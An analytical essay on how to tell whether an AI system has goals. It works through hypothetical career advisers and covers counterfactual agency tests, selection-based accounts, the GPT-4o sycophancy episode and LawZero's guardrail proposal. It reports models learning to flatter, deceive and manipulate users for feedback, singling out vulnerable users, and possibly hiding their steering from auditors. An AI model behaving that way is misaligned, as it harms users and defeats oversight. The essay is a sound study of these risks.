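More varied behaviour makes a goal easier to establish. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a unity condition. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. A physiological account is unlikely to show what these behaviours have in common, but the goal of getting food does, which justifies including it in the explanation. Suppose an adviser names engineering, plays down nurses' salaries to students who hesitate, and flatters the mathematical ability of those who don't. No single bias in its data would obviously produce all of this, but the goal of recruiting engineers would. Chatbots that write whole paragraphs therefore give an observer far more evidence of whether they have a goal than an adviser limited to one word.

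### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective and that it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with variations on the mouse example.

In one variation there is no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG is 0 here, because a system can't score above 0 for an outcome it can't affect. They answer that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a defect, because a maze without cheese is a bad place to find out whether a mouse likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues present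 the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The goal of ending up in the hole again scores 0, for the same reason. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the modeller could count falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes. A goal that favours one of them could then score above 0, so the score depends on which outcomes the modeller treats as distinct.

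Their hardest case to answer is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The recruiting adviser might likewise be seeking engineers in general or recruits for one firm, and if that firm hires every engineer, the two goals predict the same answers.

The measure sometimes favours one specification over another. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a small grid in which they enlarged the goal from one square to three. The score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, while the best-fitting goal they could find still scored about 34. The policy was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the one they had set. When two specifications predict equally well, Dennett would accept that there is no fact about which is the real goal, but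 he would hold that the tie is an objective fact.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means nothing until someone chooses the possible outcomes, the system's options and the conditions of observation. A train's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but two people who agree on that choice will agree on the speed. The same is true of MEG, so "in the eye of the beholder" overstates the problem. For safety purposes, the choice is often easy. A university that worries about recruitment can test for the goal "she becomes an engineer" without settling what other goals the adviser might have. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

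They have a more practical objection about systems that respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Students and advisers can have the same problem. A recruiting adviser that expects suspicious students to discount its answers may start mixing in some honest ones. The scores in the table are based on the assumption that students respond in a fixed way, which is reasonable for one conversation but much less so for a service people use for years.

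An obvious response to the tied pairs would be to look inside the machine. Dennett's definition doesn't help with this, because it counts anything the strategy can predict as an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked inside copies of a language model that they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every word fragment and others on a single random fragment, as a rough stand-in for rewards that are rare and require foresight. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems.

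Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. Their networks were tiny and they looked at weights instead of activity, so this doesn't refute Xu and Rivera's earlier result. But Xu and Rivera detected how often a model had received feedback in training, which is very different from what the model aims at. A student couldn't use their classifier to find out whether her adviser was accurate or fit-seeking.

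## The counterfactual test: would the answers change if their effects changed?

The accurate and fit-seeking advisers give different advice only when students react to advice in unusual ways. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of an agent that is a firm setting its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price. The paper contrasts the firm with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock holds back water as well as a plug would, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

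Kenton and colleagues think the rock is a problem for the method of Orseau and colleagues, which uses only a system's actual behaviour and so may mistake a chance fit for a goal. They also say the method works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, as an adviser limited to one word does.

### A mouse on ice

To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues put a mouse in the middle of three squares, from which it can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

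pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because setting off to the left will then usually land it on the right.

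Object-level variables describe the events of a single run: which way the mouse sets off, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind those events: how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually is and what policy the mouse follows. Causal models commonly assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. This assumption fails for agents, because changing how slippery the ice is also changes the mouse's policy.

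The two kinds of variable are easiest to tell apart over many runs. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, the mouse has no chance to adapt, but if she moves it for every run, the mouse can learn. Only the second change alters a mechanism, and a test for agency requires that kind of change.

Kenton and colleagues say this test distinguishes directed influence on a variable from the incidental influence a decision might have. In their view, only a system that adapts in this way can be said to be trying to influence the variable systematically. A later post by several of the same researchers, *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), accordingly treats influence and adaptation as separate dimensions of agency. A language model that talks to millions of people has far more influence than one that talks only to its developers,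 but the size of its audience has no bearing on whether it adapts.

### When students do the opposite

Suppose students used to follow the advice three times in four but now do the opposite three times in four, regardless of which career suits them. Suppose also that every adviser can find this out.

The fit-seeking adviser now does best by naming the career that doesn't suit the student. The recruiting adviser does best by saying "nursing" to everyone. The accurate adviser still names the career that fits, because the student's aptitudes haven't changed, and the skewed adviser still says "engineering". For a thousand students, half of them suited to each career, the expected results are:

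| Adviser | Its answers after the reversal | Students in a fitting career, before and after | Engineers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Unchanged | 750, then 250 | 500, then 500 |
| Fit-seeking | Names the career that doesn't fit | 750, then 750 | 500, then 500 |
| Skewed | Unchanged | 500, then 500 | 750, then 250 |
| Recruiting | Always "nursing" | 500, then 500 | 750, then 750 |

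This breaks both ties in the predictive scores. The accurate and skewed advisers give the same answers as before, so their effect on students changes, while the fit-seeking and recruiting advisers change their answers and their effect stays the same.

The fit-seeking adviser is now misreporting for the students' own good. It used to name the right career only because that was the best way to get students into it. It gets better results than the accurate adviser, with 500 more students ending up in a suitable career. But the one student in four who still takes the advice gets a false answer with no sign that anything has changed, and so does a parent who reads it over her shoulder. A reader can rely on a fit-seeking source only if she knows how it expects her to react.

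Reversing the effect of the advice is a more informative test than removing it. If students ignored the advice completely, nothing the recruiting adviser said would produce more engineers, so it would have no reason to prefer one answer to another. Kenton and colleagues have to assume that agents always break such ties in the same way, so that they never switch policy for no reason. If the effect were reversed, an adviser that was steering students would have something to gain by changing its answers.

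Enrolment records alone can't show whether an adviser aims to produce engineers or only to fill the engineering course, but a further experiment can. The university could make students' careers independent of their courses and tell the adviser. If the adviser still changes its answers when students start enrolling in the opposite course, it is aiming at enrolment for its own sake. If it stops adapting, enrolment was only a means. But Kenton and colleagues warn that the result depends on which variables the investigator includes. An investigator who included enrolments but left out careers would label enrolment as the goal in both cases.

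### The thermostat and the frozen policy

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent because it doesn't adapt. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room.

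They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and can't respond to new effects. The training process would have produced a different policy if the system's actions had led to different effects, so the agent is the training process, not the finished policy.

The test can miss the role of training if it is applied only to the finished adviser. Suppose developers reward an adviser whenever a student ends up in a suitable career, and then freeze it. If students later start doing the opposite of what it says, the frozen adviser still names the career that fits, just as the accurate adviser does. The two would differ only if the developers retrained the rewarded adviser on these contrary students. Selection-based accounts start from the fact that the rewarded adviser gives its answers because of the effects such answers had during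 training.

In the comments on the post announcing *Discovering Agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. The author was interested in "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. People qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

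If the system always includes its makers, almost anything useful counts as an agent. The publisher of a tide table would change the layout if pilots kept misreading it, but this shows only that the publisher has aims. It makes more sense to test an AI adviser together with any training that runs automatically, but without the staff who might step in.

Even with automatic training, the test can give a misleading result. Suppose the skewed adviser's developers retrain it each year on the careers of the latest students, and it recommends whichever career is more common. After the reversal, recommending engineering produces mostly nurses, so the retrained adviser recommends nursing to everyone, exactly as the recruiting adviser would. That produces mostly engineers, so the following year it recommends engineering again. An auditor who checked after one year would mistake it for the recruiting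 adviser, although nothing in the process favours engineers. Kenton and colleagues require the learning to settle before anyone measures the policy, but this adviser's learning never settles.

Training data can also let a system adapt when its designers think they have prevented it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop content recommenders from pushing people towards more extreme and predictable views. The recommender would earn its reward from clicks predicted by a model of the user, not from real clicks. But developers commonly fit such a model to data from past users. If people's opinions responded differently to the content, the data would change, and so would the predicted clicks and the recommendations. The recommender would therefore still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

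Dividing a system into an adviser and a follower can also hide its aim. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an "actor" follows its advice. The critic only gives information, and its objective is accuracy. A diagram that leaves out the actor's objective makes it look as if the system isn't trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues say this is a mistake, because in practice the critic and the actor together are trying to get reward. The same could be true of an information-only AI if another program automatically carried out its advice.

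### How the system learns of the change

A system can't adapt to a change it gets no information about. Kenton and colleagues imagine the mouse facing the same ice repeatedly until its behaviour settles, which strictly speaking would take infinitely many runs.

An adviser that can see what its students did needs far fewer of them to detect the reversal. Students used to defy the advice one time in four and now defy it three times in four, so each defiant student multiplies the odds of a reversal by three, and each obedient one divides them by three. Suppose the adviser starts with odds of 99 to 1 that nothing has changed. Once it has seen five more defiant students than obedient ones, a reversal is more likely than not, with odds of 243 to 99. This takes about ten students on average.

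If the adviser never learns what happens to the people it advises, an auditor can tell it about the reversal. This works on language models even though their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed during use. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) base their definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. They say a thermostat does not adapt, but a language model has "contextual" adaptation because it adjusts its responses to the conversation so far.

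This doesn't quite fit the word "policy", because a policy in the textbook sense already covers every possible history, so a model that reverses its advice after hearing about contrary students is still following the same policy. A commenter on the post made a similar objection, that agents that can reflect can switch policy in response to a single event, which blurs the line between mechanisms and object-level variables. The reader who had asked about reflexes also asked how to divide up the variables of a physical system, and the author replied that a repeated game provides a natural division. For a chatbot, an auditor could treat each question as one run and check how the model answers the next question after it hears about the reversal.

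A model can also adjust to a conversation without adapting to the effects of its answers. In their post, MacDermott and colleagues describe a sycophantic language model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings, and suggest that its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. But the model may only have learned that text written for people with those leanings tends to agree with them. To test this, an auditor could tell the model that this user enjoys disagreement. If the model is trying to please her, it should start to disagree.

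A capable enough system could hide its steering from the test. If the recruiting adviser suspects an audit, it does best to keep saying "engineering", because a sudden switch would reveal the steering. A reversal in its answers is therefore much stronger evidence that it is steering than unchanged answers are that it isn't.

### When the truth changes too

The true answers to some questions depend on how students react to advice, unlike the answer to which career suits a student. Suppose the university asks the accurate adviser what proportion of students follow its advice. The true answer falls from 75% to 25% after the reversal, and the adviser's answer falls with it. A careless auditor would wrongly conclude from this change that the adviser is steering.

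Kenton and colleagues include a check that deals with this. The experimenter cuts the output off from its effects and sees whether the output still responds to the change. Here, the auditor could arrange for nobody to read the answer and make sure the adviser knows this. The accurate adviser would still go from 75% to 25%, so it can't be changing its answer for the sake of the answer's effects. If an adviser changes its answer only when somebody will read it, it is probably doing so because of the effect on the reader.

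The check is harder to apply to a question like "Will this student become an engineer?" if she will hear the forecast. The forecast may affect what she does, so an honest forecaster also has to consider whether anyone will read it.

### Tests on language models

Several experiments have examined whether language models notice when their actions start to have different results. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes partway through. All the models except DeepSeek completed the first set in fewer rounds than people did. But all except DeepSeek also made more perseverative errors (sticking to the old rule) than random errors, while people made more random errors.

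*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model meant to imitate human participants in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of a reward, 80% and 20%, swapped halfway through. Over 32 simulated runs, it shifted only weakly and inconsistently away from the option that had become less likely to give a reward, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. By contrast, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reported that people and language models behaved similarly in a task where two hidden sets of rules alternated and only feedback revealed a switch.

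These tasks measure whether a model can adapt when the feedback makes clear what counts as success. They don't show whether it would change an honest answer because of what readers do with it. A model that fails them might still have a goal but be slow to detect that its old way of pursuing that goal has stopped working.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way through mazes. They showed it the whole maze as text and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in the smallest mazes (7 × 7 squares) and 78.7% in the largest (15 × 15). Every move was optimal when there were no walls, but only 66.6% were optimal where the walls were densest.

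The researchers then changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start and the goal. Over 300 pairs of mazes, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. This suggests that the model was responding to where the goal was rather than relying on a habit such as usually going right.

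Arghal and colleagues did the equivalent of moving the mouse's cheese without changing the ice, since "up" always moved the model up. To test whether the model adapts when the effects of its actions change, they would have had to make "up" move it down and let it discover the change.

Arghal and colleagues also put keys in some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers conjecture that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The skewed adviser's lean towards engineering could have a similar origin.

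They also trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best ones identified about 70% of squares correctly and were good at approximately locating the model and the goal. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed maze, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real one. Many of its mistakes may therefore come from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than from not pursuing the goal.

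The link between these internal maps and the model's choices is less clear. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a maze with the goal or the model in a different place. This didn't change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in all layers at once always changed it. The information therefore matters to the choice, but they couldn't trace it to any single layer they tested.

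These results are hard to apply to systems that only answer questions. In the mazes, the prompt gave the model its goal, and each move had an immediate, visible result. Someone who asks a system which career suits her hasn't told it to bring about any outcome, and the effect of the answer may appear years later, where the system can't observe it.

Arghal and colleagues also hid most of the maze until the model came near. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and it almost never reasoned about its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, didn't walk into walls but otherwise had the same problems. To discover a reversal from its own records, an adviser would need to reason about its past answers, so models like these might miss one even if they were trying to steer, though newer models may do better.

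A more direct experiment would give a language model a student's record and evidence that students now do the opposite of what the model recommends, and ask only which career suits her. If the prompt also told the model to get her into the right career, a reversed answer might show only that the model follows instructions.

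## Selection-based accounts: answers that exist because of their effects

A frozen adviser fails the counterfactual test for agency, even if its developers trained it by rewarding it for getting students into suitable careers. On selection-based accounts, that history of rewards is enough to make its influence goal-directed.

### Wright's analysis

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed the best-known account of this kind in an article of 1973 and a book of 1976. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, sets out his formula. A system does B for the sake of a goal G when both of these hold:

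- B tends to bring about G.
- B occurs because it has that tendency.

Koons (1998) attributes the same analysis to Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with redirecting the debate about what functions are, and sees much of the later literature as refining Wright's idea.

The recruiting adviser says "engineering" because that answer makes the student more likely to become an engineer. The skewed adviser's answer has the same effect, but the adviser gives it because engineers are over-represented in its data. So only the recruiting adviser answers for the sake of producing more engineers. This criterion also distinguishes the accurate adviser from the fit-seeking one, without anyone having to find students who react to advice in unusual ways. However, an auditor has to know why the answers occur, which transcripts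 don't show.

Explaining an answer by its effects does not require causes that work backwards in time. In training, the careers of last year's students determine the rewards, and those rewards determine what this year's student hears. That such explanations seem to need backward causation is an old complaint, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists it among the reasons why talk of purposes remains controversial in biology.

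A more serious problem is that "because" is too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose hose springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it, so the leak persists because it releases gas, but nobody would say that the hose leaks in order to release gas. The course notes *Functional explanation* also describe Wright's causal condition as too weak to exclude mere effects. An adviser's bias could persist in the same way. If the skewed adviser sends everyone into engineering, the nursing faculty might close, leaving nobody to complain about the adviser. The bias would then persist because of the closure, without being aimed at causing it.

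### Selected effects and the accidental duplicate

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a stricter version based on natural selection. In their version, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in earlier generations. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped. This version requires competition between variants, some of which left more copies because of what they did. The leak and the skewed adviser whose critics disappeared don't meet this requirement, because neither had rivals.

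Selection can favour an effect that is bad for nearly everyone. Buller discusses the segregation distorter, a gene that disables sperm carrying the other version of the chromosome. In males with one copy of the gene, it ends up in 95–99% of the working sperm instead of half. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. The gene survives because it disrupts sperm production, so this effect meets the definition, but biologists don't call it the gene's function. That is awkward for a theory of biological functions, because "function" suggests a contribution to the organism, but it isn't a problem for a theory of steering. Flattery that survives in a chatbot because users reward it is there for the sake of the reward, even if it harms the users and embarrasses the company.

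The standard objection to these accounts concerns a duplicate with no history. In Donald Davidson's version, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and happens to rearrange its molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy talks and behaves just as he would. But its parts have no history of selection, so on Millikan's account its heart has no function and it has no beliefs or intentions. To many people, this result seems to refute such accounts.

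Millikan accepts the result. She had described a similar double in 1984 and denied that it would have ideas or hopes. Neander argued that biologists already classify by history, so a cow-shaped thing formed by accident in a swamp wouldn't be a cow. She also argued that intuitions about impossible creatures are a poor guide to what a scientific theory should imply. Both replies are reasonable in biology.

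Selection-based accounts help less in disputes about safety. If a random process happened to produce the same weights as a recruiting adviser, the resulting program would lack the history of selection that an ordinary copy inherits. But it would recruit engineers just as well as the original, and a university should keep both away from its students. History therefore matters to safety mainly as evidence. Knowing what training selected for helps to predict what sort of program it produced and what more of the same training would do.

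### What different kinds of training select for

An answer-only system can go through several kinds of selection, some of which take place after its developers have finished training it. For a system that advises students, they reach different distances into a student's life:

| What decides which answers survive | Effect that it selects for | How far that effect reaches into a student's life |
|---|---|---|
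| Match with a fixed body of text | None, because the text already exists | Not at all |
| Scores from paid raters | The rater's approval | Not at all, because no student has seen the answer |
| Students' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | The student's reaction on reading | Minutes |
| Choice of the model version that keeps most users | Return visits | Weeks or months |
| Survival in the market | Revenue | Years, and it depends on who pays |

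Predicting a fixed body of text can produce the accurate adviser or the skewed one. Suppose a typical nurse's school record triples the odds of nursing over engineering, and a typical engineer's does the reverse. If the data contain equal numbers of nurses and engineers, the likelier career is always the one the record favours. But if engineers outnumber nurses by nine to one, the odds for a student with a nurse's record are still three to one in favour of engineering. A predictor that outputs the likelier career then outputs "engineering" for every student. None of this depends on what any student did after hearing an answer.

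Selection by raters produces an accurate adviser if they can check the answers, and otherwise favours answers that look right to them. Raters who admire engineers would give high scores to an adviser that always says "engineering". Its transcripts would look like the recruiting adviser's, but its target would be the raters' approval, and its scores wouldn't fall if every student ignored it.

Thumbs-up buttons select for telling the student what she hoped to hear, so they don't reliably produce any of the four advisers. To get the fit-seeking adviser, developers would have to wait until they knew whether the student's career suited her, and reward the adviser if it did. The recruiting adviser needs a reward for each new engineer, which might come from a developer who wants more engineers or one who earns a fee whenever a student enrols on an engineering course. Choosing versions by retention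 could favour an adviser that leaves the student slightly unsure, because one that settles her question gives her no reason to return.

In the market, the fee could lead to advisers that steer more students into engineering, even if nobody intends it. If ten companies sell advisers and engineering firms pay for referrals, the companies whose advisers happen to send more students into engineering will have more money to expand. This kind of selection is slow and noisy, since companies also fail because of high prices or bad management. But it covers the widest range of effects, because it can act on anything that eventually affects revenue.

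Selection for an effect doesn't guarantee that the finished program represents that effect. If naming the suitable career always worked best during training, a reward for suitable careers and a reward for correct answers would favour the same rule, although on Wright's analysis only the first would make the adviser answer for the student's sake. The two rewards favour different rules when some students react differently. Suppose one student in ten does the opposite of whatever she hears, and something in her record shows this. A reward for correct answers would still favour telling her the truth, but a reward for suitable careers would favour misleading her and being honest with the other nine.

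### Evidence from chatbots

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model pleased users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT affected these users only through what it wrote to them.

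Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the company's first explanation thin but welcomed this one's detail about how OpenAI builds its updates. Developers start with a model that already predicts text, train it on examples of ideal responses, and then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

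Users' reactions favoured the same model again before its launch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after positive results in A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product. Even without user feedback in the training run, choosing between versions this way would have favoured whatever pleased people.

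OpenAI's proposed remedy also fits Wright's analysis. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would probably reduce flattery that people come to regret, but it would still select answers for their effects on users, only over a longer period. An adviser rewarded for a student's satisfaction a year later would have been selected for its effects on that whole year.

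OpenAI changed several things at once, so the link between the thumbs-up reward and the flattery is the company's own diagnosis, not an experimental result. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested the link directly a few months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback.

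When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A constant bias like the skewed adviser's would have shown up with all users, whereas selection for effects should produce answers that change according to who will reward them. Such answers are also hard for an auditor to find, since 98% of the conversations look fine. Adding safety training or using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated and the models were small by later standards, so the experiments show what this kind of reward can produce, not how often such manipulation happens in commercial products.

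Real people seem to create the same incentive. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, even though these answers made them less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel. A company that chose between versions of a model by user retention would therefore tend to keep the sycophantic one.

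### Consequence invariance

LawZero proposes training a predictor without any selection of this kind. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that if training has no information about whether an estimate led to good or bad results in the world, it can't teach the predictor to bias its estimates towards those that lead to good results. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the quantity that training minimises, the way each step changes the predictor, and the choice among saved versions. None of these may favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers.

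Training may still penalise the predictor for giving the wrong probability that a student who hears "engineering" will become an engineer, but not for causing her to become one.

Bengio and colleagues turn this into a formal condition by considering ways of swapping possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Write σ for such a swap, and σQ for the predictor Q after the swap. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

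P(next predictor is σQ′ | current predictor is σQ) = P(next predictor is Q′ | current predictor is Q).

The condition requires training to treat equally probable futures alike. A reward for people becoming engineers breaks it. Suppose becoming an engineer and becoming a nurse are equally probable futures, and σ swaps them. The condition would require the reward to push the swapped predictor towards nurses, but the reward pushes every predictor towards engineers.

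An example in the same paper shows what a predictor cannot do if it satisfies the symmetry itself. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecast affects which way it moves. If the predictor gives a 60% chance of "up", the chance becomes 60%, and the same holds for any forecast between 25% and 75%. A predictor without this symmetry could drive the number to 10 by forecasting "up" as more likely whenever the number is below 10 and "down" as more likely whenever it is above.

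Swapping up and down is a symmetry of this world. A predictor that respects it and leans towards "up" at 5 must lean equally towards "down" at −5. Such a predictor can't drive the number to 10, because that requires leaning towards "up" at both. It can still drive the number to 0 by leaning towards "down" at 5 and "up" at −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express, which they don't analyse.

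They prove that an ideal predictor has the symmetry. A real predictor won't have it exactly, because its errors can be lopsided, and a randomly initialised network almost certainly starts out lopsided. Their requirement therefore applies to the training process and not to every predictor along the way, so training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

### LawZero's safety argument

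The ideal predictor in this argument gives the probabilities obtained by applying Bayes' rule to a broad prior and a fixed dataset. The designers specify a harm and put a guardrail around the real predictor. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the real predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of the harm compared with giving no answer, and it withholds the answer if the estimate reaches a set threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the ideal predictor, using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an acceptable amount.

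The argument has three components:

- **S1.** The harms in question require coordination. To get past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate danger many times or very badly, in ways that fit together.
- **S2.** Dangerous predictors are rare among predictors that are about equally accurate.
- **S3.** Training doesn't greatly increase their share, because it contains no signal that favours them.

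To make S2 and S3 precise, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones overall. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. The theorem states that at every step t of training,

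P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes a few lines. The probability of having a dangerous predictor at step t is an average over the bands B:

P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(dangerous | B) × P_t(B).

Each P_t(dangerous | B) is at most C_bad × P_0(dangerous | B) by the definition of C_bad, where step 0 is the random start. This is at most C_bad × R_shell by the definition of R_shell. The average weighted by P_t(B) is also at most C_bad × R_shell, because the weights add up to 1. For example, if one predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times as common, the risk is at most one in a billion.

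The inequality is useful only if both numbers in it are small, and the paper doesn't prove that either is. It assumes that C_bad exists and argues informally that it should be modest. It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor were ideal. This needs to be assumed because many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. A weaker result holds without the assumption about C_bad. With enough training, the predictor approaches the ideal one and becomes as safe as the ideal one is. But this result doesn't show that the predictor is safe earlier in training.

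### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose severely harming 100 users requires 100 wrongly approved replies per user, and 1% of equally accurate predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative.

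That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, though. One shared mistake can produce 10,000 errors at once. If one in a million equally accurate predictors systematically underestimates psychological harm, the fraction of dangerous predictors could be about one in a million, however many replies the harm requires. The skewed adviser is a simple example. One bias in its data leads it to give the same wrong answer to thousands of students, which would be extremely unlikely if its errors were independent.

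One reply in the paper is that errors across many outputs raise a predictor's loss, which tends to put it in a different band. The main bound still includes such a predictor, because R_shell is the largest fraction in any band. A more detailed bound in the paper's appendix does better because it weights each band by the chance that training is in that band.

The appendix also replaces independence with a geometric argument, which represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent question. If the space has a million dimensions and 100 of them matter to a harmful plan, an arrow pointing in a random direction has, on average, 0.01% of its squared length in those 100. If the plan works only when that share is at least 1%, then by the paper's formula the fraction of dangerous predictors is below 10^−7,860.

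This figure depends on errors pointing in random directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful errors can be far less rare if they line up with directions in which a network can vary a lot with little change in its loss. Neural networks use the same internal features to answer many questions, so this could easily happen, though how often it does is an empirical question.

The paper suggests training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. The low-loss end matters most, but nobody can estimate the fraction of dangerous predictors there by drawing networks at random, because a randomly initialised network is essentially never accurate. The paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics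 for sampling rare states.

### Purposes inherited from human text

Predicting fixed text satisfies the rule about consequences, but people wrote that text for reasons. An engineering association's brochure calls nursing a dead end because similar sentences have recruited engineers before, so the sentence exists because of its effect. If the skewed adviser's data contain thousands of such brochures and it repeats their claims, it passes on other people's steering, even though nothing selected the adviser itself for recruiting anyone.

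LawZero addresses this by changing the data through a process called contextualization, which rewrites "nursing is a dead end" as a record that a certain association made this claim in a certain year. The record is true even if the claim is false. The predictor must then treat the claim itself as a separate statement of unknown truth and give it the probability that best explains all the records together. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if somebody flooded the internet with assertions that the earth is flat, a predictor trained this way would mostly learn more about the people making them.

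This should work well when the data include independent measurements, such as what nurses earn and how many leave the profession. It is less reassuring when nearly all the evidence comes from interested parties. Bengio and colleagues require that the data not be adversarially selected. They expect facts to explain the records better than other hypotheses do, but treat this as a premise to test. So far they have specified what contextualization must achieve but not a complete method for doing it.

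They also wouldn't start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. That rules out the cheapest way to build the system, although they think experiments with such a model could still provide useful evidence.

### A goal that training did not reward

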